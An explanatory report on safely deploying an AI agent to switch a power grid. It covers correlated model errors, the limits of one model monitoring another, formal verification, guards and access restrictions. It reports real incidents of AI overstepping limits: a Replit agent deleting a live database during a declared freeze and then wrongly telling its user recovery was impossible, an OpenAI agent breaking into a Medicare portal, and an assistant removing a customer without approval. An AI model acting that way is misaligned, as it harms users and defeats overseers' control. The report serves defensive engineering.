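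The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed in every one of those cases, although fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance. Used as a fallback for the Virginia program, the Irvine program would never have given a fully correct result when it was needed.

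The students found the same parts of the problem difficult, although they had not copied from each other. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The experiment used versions of one short program, written mostly by inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that multiple versions may be less reliable than would be expected if they failed independently, not that they are useless. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people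 are trying the method again now that language models write code cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they will probably share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Shared errors among language models

Different language models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. If that trend continues, the agents good enough to run a power network will also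 be the most likely to share errors with other good models.

Voting does little to correct shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

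Measuring models in pairs can also understate how often all the models in a larger group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics questions, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent. A calculation from the correlations between pairs had predicted 2.3 percent. That 5.2 percent is only 17 questions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

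Some of these shared errors may be correct answers, since some benchmark questions have wrong official answers. Exam questions also differ from switching commands. But the three studies used different subjects and models, and all found that the models' errors overlap far more than chance would predict.

### Using one model to check another

An operator might ask a second language model to review each of the switching agent's commands. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers miss the same error. If they miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is:

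p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap due to shared weaknesses.

In a test of 15 openly available models on true and false claims, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with a second method of reading the models' internal signals. The models were wrong so often that chance accounted for about half of these shared errors.

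At the low error rates that a grid requires, the benefit of adding a second model depends almost entirely on how correlated the two models' errors are. Suppose each model misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss one in a million. With a correlation of 0.26, both would miss about one in 3,800, so adding the second model would reduce misses by a factor of about four instead of 1,000. With a correlation of 0.36, both would miss about one in 2,800. These estimates assume that a correlation measured on ordinary claims also holds for rare switching errors, but the true correlation could be higher or lower.

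A checking model is also likely to misjudge an agent more skilled than itself. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated weaker models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A model checking a superintelligent agent would probably block good commands when its own judgment was wrong, and still pass mistakes they share.

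An operator could use several models and let any one of them veto a command, so that a dangerous command would get through only if every model missed it. But if 15 models each wrongly and independently blocked 1 percent of safe commands, together they would block about 14 percent, or 1,400 commands a year. Dispatchers who had to review that many false alarms might stop reading them carefully.

Gorbett and colleagues propose an easier test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether closing a switch would leave a line live and whether it would leave the line dead. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the models' written answers, this exposed between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors. The test can't catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and it helps least with the models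 that contradict themselves least.

A second model is therefore a useful extra layer, but engineers should not multiply its error rate by the agent's as if their errors were independent. The power-tracing program is a better guard against the main hazard because engineers can check the network diagram and permit register it shares with the agent, whereas nobody can list everything that two language models learned from the same text.

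### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to give up "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, mainly through alignment (training it to pursue what its developers intend). They want engineers to concentrate instead on "safe use of AI", which means designing the whole system so that it stays safe even when the model is wrong.

They argue that nobody knows exactly how a large model works, so nobody can show that it will always behave properly. Further training removes some bad behaviour, but a model has a huge number of defects, each too rare to find. Engineers should therefore treat the model as untrusted, check it from outside, and add several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident. Their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), cites nuclear plants, which have one system for normal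 control, another that intervenes as the plant approaches its limits, and a third that shuts it down.

One objection is that a guard can check simple physical limits but cannot judge the long-run merit of a plan that its makers cannot follow. Suppose the switching agent rearranges the network before a storm. Each of its 40 commands keeps crews safe and every line below its limit, so the guard allows them all. Three hours later, the storm takes out one line and the hospital loses power, because the new arrangement had left it with only that connection. The plan was bad even though each command was safe, and the agent may have had reasons for it that no dispatcher understood.

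Bloomfield and Rushby's own requirements strengthen this reply, because they want AI-based checkers to be diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Such a checker may not exist for an agent that outperforms every available expert. The longer report accepts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, would be infeasible to guard.

Engineers can turn some judgements about whether a plan is good into limits. A guard requiring the hospital to always have two separate connections would have stopped the storm plan at the command that removed one of them. But such rules stop only the bad plans that somebody has foreseen, and they also block some good ones, such as a plan that would save more of the network by briefly giving up the hospital's second connection.

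The dispute is partly about which harms matter most in a given job. Bloomfield and Rushby have the better case on the danger to line workers, because a guard can check the outcome that matters and engineers can test the guard. For the quality of a storm plan, somebody has to trust the agent's judgement or do without it, so evidence about the agent itself is needed. Even the division of the target relied on an assumption about the agent, that it issues at most one dangerous command in 10,000.

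Bloomfield and Rushby were less worried about this limit because they doubted that superintelligence was near. In October 2025 they wrote that general intelligence requires real intelligence and that current technology was "a long way from delivering that". They thought the urgent danger was AI only slightly more capable than existing systems, and considered the focus on existential threats a distraction. The mathematical proofs and network break-ins that AI models achieved in late 2026 make the forecast look too cautious, though they do not show that an agent could run a power grid better than its dispatchers. The advice to build guards holds either way, but agents whose plans no guard can judge may arrive sooner than Bloomfield and Rushby expected.

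## Proving properties of the agent, its plans and its code

Testing covers only the cases that testers run, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of. If the hypothetical switching agent's network has 200 switches, they can be open or closed in about 10⁶⁰ combinations, which is too many to test, but a short proof can cover them all.

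People who want to "prove that an agent is safe" may mean any of four things, which differ greatly in difficulty.

| Subject of the proof | Example on the network | Difficulty in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The neural network inside the agent | No wording of an instruction leads to a dangerous command | Feasible only for far smaller networks and simpler properties |
| The guard | It never allows a command that puts voltage on a line with an open permit | Practical for a small program with a clear rule |
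| One plan or program from the agent | These 40 commands never cut off the hospital | Practical if somebody can state the requirement exactly |
| The whole system in a model of the world | Agent, guard, network and crews together cause at most one dangerous event in 1,000 years | Feasible for simplified models, but still a research goal for a real grid |

### Bounding a neural network's outputs

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long series of simple calculations. A program called a verifier can prove properties of the network by computing limits on its outputs for a whole range of inputs at once.

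Suppose a tiny network sets the output y of a small generator according to the demand x, both in megawatts:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Each "max" is one network unit, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when demand is between 0 and 2.

The simplest method finds limits for each unit separately. The first unit gives between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct, but the upper one is too loose to rule out 1.5. It combines the first unit's highest value with the second unit's lowest, although no single level of demand produces both.

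The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. Below 1, the second unit gives zero, so y = x, which is at most 1. Above 1, both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds.

The best verifiers combine this kind of splitting with linear bounds on each unit. Each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Tighter bounds make most of the splits unnecessary, but verifiers still run out of time on hard problems.

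Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner settled 94 percent of the 3,373 tasks in the main section, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violated it. The networks ranged in size from 100 parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, to 138 million parameters. Two were image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind language models, and had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their leading models, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and more than 10 million times as many as either transformer.

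The properties were also modest. For the transformers, the verifiers had to show that the answer stays the same if every pixel changes by up to one brightness step in 255. Both classifiers classified only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly. In another benchmark, a language model turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classified those numbers. The verifiers checked only the small network, so the proofs do not cover the language model.

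One benchmark from power engineering uses neural networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters to predict how to run generators at the lowest cost. Verifiers check how badly a prediction could violate the limits on line loads, generator output and voltage. The changes in demand that the benchmark allows do not exactly match physical laws, as its designers acknowledge, but this is still a realistic use of the method. Engineers could verify a small network that estimates line loads for the switching agent, but not the agent itself. The agent is too large, and they would also have to define mathematically which of all possible messages from dispatchers are dangerous to act on.

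### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. In the main section of the competition, the verifier that finished fourth gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to supply a proof that another program can check whenever they report that a property holds.

The same arrangement would let people use the work of an agent they do not trust. The agent supplies a proof with its plan or program, and a small checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. The checker needs no information about how the agent reached its plan. This works because a proof can be far easier to check than to find. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes leaving the hard search to AI while the checker "stays small and trusted".

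Suppose the switching agent must show that a line will be dead after a command. It lists everything in the network that will be live. The checker confirms that every power source is on the list, that the line is not, and that no closed switch or other connection joins something on the list to something off it. Electricity then has no path to the line, because any path from a source would need such a connection. The checker looks at each connection once, and it rejects a false list no matter how capable the agent is.

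An ordinary program could produce this list as easily as the agent. The method becomes more valuable when the evidence is hard to find, for example when the agent must show that the network will remain stable after any single fault. A plan could then be acceptable even if no dispatcher could have devised it, or even followed it. This partly solves the problem of supervising a superintelligent agent, but only for requirements that somebody has stated precisely.

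### Proofs by the million lines

Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing the proofs. In 2026, AI removed much of that labour in mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who specialise in formal proof, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). Axios reported in *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) that five leading journals had accepted articles based on machine-checkable proofs by the company Axiom. In August, OpenAI published ten results with proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language, each costing under $2,000. Willison points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

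The largest proofs are now too long for anyone to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a machine lent by Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics manuscripts containing an error that such a check would have caught. It posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had been machine-checked, and Xena confirms that they lacked the Lean code that came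 with about 45 percent of the manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

Lean code alone does not guarantee that a paper is right, because the code may prove a different statement. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which a single "exotic" sphere is enough to disprove. An exotic sphere is a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) cites a build report in which Lean accepted the proof of one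 such counterexample, while the papers state that infinitely many exist.

An engineer who receives a machine-checked proof therefore has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, so the 13 million lines of proof behind it matter little to the reader. In Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result of algebra, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

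The checker can also have faults. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, its developers fixed a flaw in July 2026 that could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. A separately written checker did not have this flaw, but it had recently had a different one. Operators should run at least two checkers on an agent's proofs, since an agent that searches hard for an acceptable proof might find such a flaw before people do.

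### AI-written software with proofs

Verified software had proved useful before AI could write it. Ammann cites a US defence research programme in which verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But the effort of verification rose steeply with the size of the software, so engineers mostly verified only small, critical parts.

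*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program met it. Models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44 percent in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are probably too low for late 2026. But the tasks were mostly short programs, and success on them does not show that AI could verify a complete grid control system.

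More recently, two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, a neural-network verifier, in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that it came second of 13 in the 2026 competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and list no incorrect answers for it in the main section. AI can evidently write good verification software quickly, but nobody has proved Vibecheck correct, so an engineer who relied on it would have only test results as evidence that its answers are right.

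The switching agent's guard is the obvious program to verify because it is small and has a clear rule. An agent could write both the guard and its proof, as long as people write or carefully check the rule.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from single programs to everything an AI system does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

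For the switching agent, the world model would cover the electrical network, the weather, equipment faults and the movements of crews. The specification might limit the probability that a command injures someone to one in ten million. Ammann suggests that a specification could also limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This would help where refusing to act is also dangerous, such as when a hospital is waiting for power.

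The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop the idea. ARIA planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other agents. The agency hoped to give AI the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had advanced so fast that the money would do more good spent on tools for them than on training specialised ones. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that it had cancelled its machine-learning part and moved £18 million to an open-source toolkit that many AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. She also thought it less likely that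 countries would agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. The programme's applications now start with cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027.

This order is sensible because software is much easier to describe exactly than a power grid or a patient. It also means the programme is starting with the cases where the main objection to guaranteed safe AI is weakest.

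### When the specification or the model is wrong

The objection is that a proof holds only for the specification and the world model, and both can be wrong. Xena gives a small example of a faulty specification. Somebody might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as follows:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, where n ≥ 3

This statement looks right, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Engineers would eventually find the mistake because they could not prove the statement. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. For example, engineers might require that the switching agent never close a switch at either end of a line with an open permit. The agent could always follow that rule and still send power to the crew backwards through a transformer.

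Errors in the world model are harder to find, and a superintelligent agent may make them matter more. Suppose the model lists a cable at twice its real capacity. A dispatcher's plans might rarely exceed the real limit, but an agent that searches thousands of plans for the fastest way to restore power will tend to choose ones that do, and each will have a valid proof.

One reply from supporters of the approach is that proofs concentrate the checking that people must do. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and their assumptions, and the programme is paying for tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A reviewer can examine a page of rules but not a trillion parameters. This argument is persuasive when the rules fit on a page, but less so if they need thousands of lines of definitions, as the classification of finite simple groups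 did.

Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with measurements while the system runs. If the model predicts that a line should carry 200 amperes and the meter reads 350, the model is wrong somewhere, and the system can stop relying on its proofs and switch to its fallback. This comparison can't reveal errors whose effects no sensor measures, so it would catch the error about the cable only if a sensor measured the cable's temperature and gave a warning early enough.

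Another reply is that the model need not be exact. Ammann wants models that can represent ignorance as well as chance, for example by giving a range for a quantity instead of a single value. A proof that holds for every cable capacity between 60 and 100 percent of the rated figure remains valid if the true capacity is 75 percent. But wider ranges rule out more plans. On a hospital ward, a range wide enough to include every patient's response to a drug might leave no useful dose that anyone could prove safe.

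Proofs are still useful despite this objection, because testing has the same weakness. A simulator also contains a model of the world, and its builders may never have written down their assumptions. A proof removes doubt about whether testers missed a case within the model, so engineers can work on the model itself. But the name "guaranteed safe" is too strong for any system that acts on the physical world.

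The approach is meant to benefit from agents' help without trusting them blindly, but Ammann also acknowledges that it is uncertain how much help people can safely take, because that still depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are. An agent that writes the world model has more influence over the result than one that writes only the proof, because a checker can reject a bad proof but not a bad description of the grid.

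### What engineers can prove about an occupied line

For the switching agent's main hazard, engineers can state the guard's rule as a theorem. For every arrangement of the switches, every list of open permits and every command:

If the guard allows the command, no line with an open permit is live afterwards.

The guard finds live lines by following closed connections outwards from each power source, so the proof must show that this search never misses a connection. If the network starts in a safe state, every sequence of allowed commands keeps it safe, including sequences in which each step looks harmless.

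Trying to prove the theorem also exposes gaps in the design, because events other than commands can break the rule. A dispatcher might open a permit for a line that is still live, or an automatic device might reclose a breaker after a fault. To prove that no line with an open permit is ever live, engineers would have to disable automatic reclosing on lines with open permits and make the register reject permits for live lines.

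They can't prove that the register is accurate, that each switch is in the position its indicator shows, or that the network diagram includes every source of power, such as a household generator that somebody has connected to the line. People have to establish these facts about the world with phone calls, voltage measurements and inspections.

As a rough estimate of the remaining risk, suppose 1,000 of the agent's 10,000 yearly commands reconnect a line after repair work, and dispatchers close a permit while the crew is still on the line once in 10,000 jobs. The guard, although proved correct, would allow one dangerous command every ten years, which is 100 times the target rate. Asking a dispatcher to confirm the command may not help, because the dispatcher consults the same register. Meeting the target through the register alone would require dispatchers to close a permit too early no more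 than once in a million jobs. Mechanical locks would also meet the target, even if crews forgot to fit them once in 100 jobs, provided they were no more likely to forget when the register was wrong.

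## Connecting the agent to existing equipment, software and suppliers

A guard that engineers have proved correct still depends on the switch positions and permits it receives. This information passes through equipment and software that different companies built over several decades, mostly before anyone thought of connecting an AI agent. Engineers connecting the hypothetical switching agent have to start with the data.

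### Readings that are wrong but look normal

Control rooms usually read and operate remote equipment through supervisory software called SCADA. Experienced dispatchers know its quirks, such as a substation display that freezes when the radio link fails, but the agent won't know them unless somebody writes them down.

The software that passes SCADA readings to the agent can also lose information. Many SCADA systems mark each reading as current, old or entered by hand. If the connecting software drops that mark, a 40-minute-old reading looks the same as a new one. An old reading also looks new if the software records the time of delivery instead of the time the meter took the reading. The agent would then seem to obey its rule to use only readings less than ten seconds old while acting on much older ones.

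Wrong units or swapped line names often produce absurd results in early tests, but a frozen reading can go unnoticed for months because it is often still correct. Engineers can catch some of these faults by comparing readings. Suppose 480 amperes flow into a substation, and the meters on two outgoing lines read 300 and 80. The current leaving must equal the current entering, so 100 amperes are unaccounted for. Either a meter is wrong or a third line is carrying current even though its breaker indicator shows it as disconnected.

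This check can miss the fault most dangerous to a repair crew. A line connected at only one end can be live while carrying almost no current, so the readings would still add up if a stuck indicator hid that connection. Finding the fault takes a voltage sensor on the line or a crew member with a tester. Connecting the agent safely may therefore require new sensors as well as software.

Data can also become less accurate over time. The main official guidance on connecting AI to existing equipment is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, including those of Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The guidance lists process models that drift over time and ways around safety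 processes among the risks of adding AI to this technology. A process model is a mathematical description of how the equipment behaves. It drifts if, for example, a utility adds a solar farm or replaces a cable without updating the model. Nothing fails on the day of the change, but the model's predictions become less accurate, so engineers can track the difference between predictions and measurements and investigate when it grows.

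### Good answers that arrive too late

A protective relay on a main power line typically has to detect a short circuit and trip the breaker within a few cycles of the alternating current, each of which lasts 20 milliseconds at 50 hertz. The relay repeats the same short calculation, so its designers can work out the longest time it will take. A language model's response time varies much more, because the model writes its answer piece by piece, often takes longer on harder problems, and may have to wait in a queue if it runs on a shared service.

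Most agents now in use do work that can wait. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents deployed by companies and asked developers how much delay they would accept. Of the 53 systems whose developers answered, 66 percent could tolerate response times of minutes or longer, and 17 percent had no set limit. In 15 of 20 projects examined closely, the agent could work in the background. Developers said that agents taking minutes were still about ten times faster than people. Only five of the projects needed real-time responses, and delay was the main difficulty for the voice agents among them.

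In a control room, the slowest response times matter more than the average. Suppose the switching agent normally answers within 20 seconds but takes more than five minutes once in 1,000 requests. That makes about ten late answers a year. Many would probably come during large storms, when several networks send requests to the same service at once.

Engineers therefore tend to use agents for planning and leave fast work to simpler controllers. The example network might divide the work as follows. The times are invented. The nine minutes come from the earlier example, in which an overloaded line overheats after 15 minutes.

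| Task | Component | Time allowed | If the component is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short circuit | Protective relay | 0.1 seconds | A backup relay trips |
| Check a command | Guard | 1 second | The command does not go out |
| Relieve an overloaded line | Agent | 9 minutes | A simple program reduces the load |
| Prepare the network for a storm | Agent | 2 hours | Dispatchers use a prewritten plan |

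The agent still has to plan fast enough to keep up with events. If it thinks for a minute before each of 40 commands, it needs 40 minutes, and the line will have overheated long before then. It could write all 40 commands at once and let an ordinary program issue them, but the later commands would be based on old readings, and even one minute of thinking breaks the ten-second rule.

One solution is for the agent to attach its assumptions to each command, for example, that line 7 is dead and breaker 12 is open. The program checks these against fresh readings just before it acts, and cancels the rest of the plan if they no longer hold. Engineers then have to make sure the network is safe wherever the plan might stop.

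A lost reply can also lead the agent to repeat a command the equipment has already carried out. When the agent gets no reply, it can't tell whether the command or the reply was lost. Sending "open breaker 12" twice is usually harmless, but sending "raise the voltage one step" twice raises it two steps. If each command has a unique number, the equipment can ignore the second copy.

### Permission to do more than the job needs

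Developers of working agents deal with unreliability mostly by restricting what the agents can do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, then used a survey to check what they had heard. The survey drew 306 valid responses, but the main results cover only the 86 people who had an agent in production or a pilot. Reliability was the main difficulty. In the survey, 38 percent ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance.

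About 68 percent of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One team's agent investigates faults in software services but has read-only access, so it writes bug reports and engineers make the repairs. Other teams let an agent make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where rule-based checks run before anything reaches the live system. Agents that serve customers often need human approval at critical steps. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a set workflow, and only in a sandbox.

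The study covers only agents that reached production or a pilot, so it can't show that these restrictions made them succeed. Participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the leading fields were technology, finance and corporate services, where a mistake seldom injures anyone. The study is still useful evidence of what developers do when they can't make a model reliable enough. Agents used in grid operation will probably need at least as many restrictions as those used in a bank's personnel department.

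The switching agent can't do its job with read-only access, so a narrow interface suits it better. The interface would accept only requests to open or close a named switch on an approved list, and would pass each request to the guard. The agent would have no general login to the control system. Two incidents show why these limits have to be built into the equipment and software as well as written in the agent's instructions.

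In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an AI coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

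The system lacked a barrier between the development database and the one that held live data. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to break it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of the two databases, better recovery tools and plans for a mode in which the agent can only discuss changes. Replit now gives each published app its own production database.

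Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), described a second, minor incident in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The booking system evidently accepted changes that its own rules forbade. A control room may have the same weakness if the dispatcher's screen hides a forbidden command that the equipment would still carry out. Engineers should therefore test the equipment's own limits by disconnecting it from the live network and sending it forbidden commands directly.

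Many companies are poorly prepared to set such limits. In a Deloitte survey that RAND cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Deciding how much authority the agent should have in an emergency is harder. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for bounded autonomy in critical infrastructure because AI designed to handle statistically representable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises. The switching agent's envelope follows this logic by requiring the agent to stop when more than two main lines are out of service. But dispatchers are busiest then and would benefit most from its help. Beyond that point, the operator could let the agent keep proposing plans but not carry them out.

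### Keeping the agent in and intruders out

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal and read parts of the portal's internal program files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

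Nobody had told OpenAI's agent to break into the Australian health department's portal. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the portal's protection to a fence that was not particularly high. OpenAI also had no effective barrier on its side. A filter outside the agent could have limited it to approved sites and published files, which were all its task required.

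In October, OpenAI said it would stop giving its frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). That is a strong barrier, but the switching agent needs outside information such as weather forecasts. A separate program could fetch the forecasts and pass them to the agent, so the agent wouldn't need an internet connection to get them.

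The breach raised no alarm at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Staff there saw the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The switching agent would issue about 2,300 commands in 83 days, so its operator needs an immediate alarm whenever the agent tries to reach anything outside its approved list. The agent also needs a separate login, so that its actions can be distinguished from a dispatcher's in the logs.

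A network operator also has to protect itself, as Services Australia did, against agents it did not install. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) recall that utilities started connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats since. They see the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes. Some older control equipment obeys any correctly formed command from its own network, so an intruder who takes over the agent's computer could use the agent's connection to control that equipment. An attacker may not need to take over the computer, because an agent that reads maintenance notes and emails may follow instructions hidden in them.

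The developers whom Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security. Many relied on measures such as read-only access for security, although 69 percent of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. Read-only access still limits the damage an intruder can do. Operators can enforce it with a one-way gateway, a device that lets data out of the control network but physically cannot carry anything back. An agent that issues commands needs a return path, so its security depends on how few kinds of message that path accepts.

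### The supplier as a component that can fail

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used closed models, which are normally available only through a supplier's service. Engineers should treat that service like any other component and ask how it can fail. A partial outage can be harder to deal with than a complete one, which is easy to notice. When only some requests fail, an agent may complete half of a switching plan and then stop. For example, on 4 December 2026 OpenAI posted *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026), a notice about its service for running agents.

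Failures can also pass through several suppliers. In April 2026, a degraded service at Services Australia prevented clinics that used MediRecords software from confirming patients' identity numbers. According to MediRecords' *Services Australia System Degradation* (2026), this also blocked electronic prescribing, Medicare claims and access to the national health record. No AI was involved, but the clinics lost these three functions because of one check that neither they nor MediRecords controlled.

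Suppose the switching agent needs four outside services: the model, an internet link, a login service and a weather feed. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, all four are available for:

0.999⁴ = 99.6 percent of the time

The agent would be unavailable for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if it needed only one service. On ordinary days, this would affect around 40 commands in total. But a storm that damages power lines can also cut communications, so many of the failures would come when the network most needs switching.

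Pendleton and colleagues describe how the power grid increasingly relies on AI, which itself relies on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the agent meant to restore power. They also warn that AI will gradually replace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course, and that repairs will become much more expensive once AI is built into critical systems. However, they discuss AI in general, and agents that directly control equipment are a small part of that discussion.

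Such failures are more serious because a few suppliers dominate the market. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has warned that one attack on AI systems could disrupt several industries (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026). If 100 networks used the same supplier, they could all lose their agents in the same hour, and none could borrow a working agent from a neighbour.

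### Retired and withdrawn models

Grid equipment often lasts for decades, but suppliers replace AI models every few months and eventually retire the old ones. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that a newer model can break a working agent because the agent's instructions and tests are tuned to the old model's behaviour. Some teams run old models alongside new ones for this reason. A model update may produce no error message, and the first sign of a problem may be that the agent performs the steps of a task in a different order.

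A supplier may also retire a model before the operator has collected enough evidence about it. Even with an independent guard, the switching agent needs three years of safe commands at one site. If the supplier retires the model after two years, the operator is left with incomplete evidence about a version it can no longer use, and the replacement needs its own approval. The operator can ask for a contract that keeps one version available for longer, but a contract cannot protect against every kind of withdrawal.

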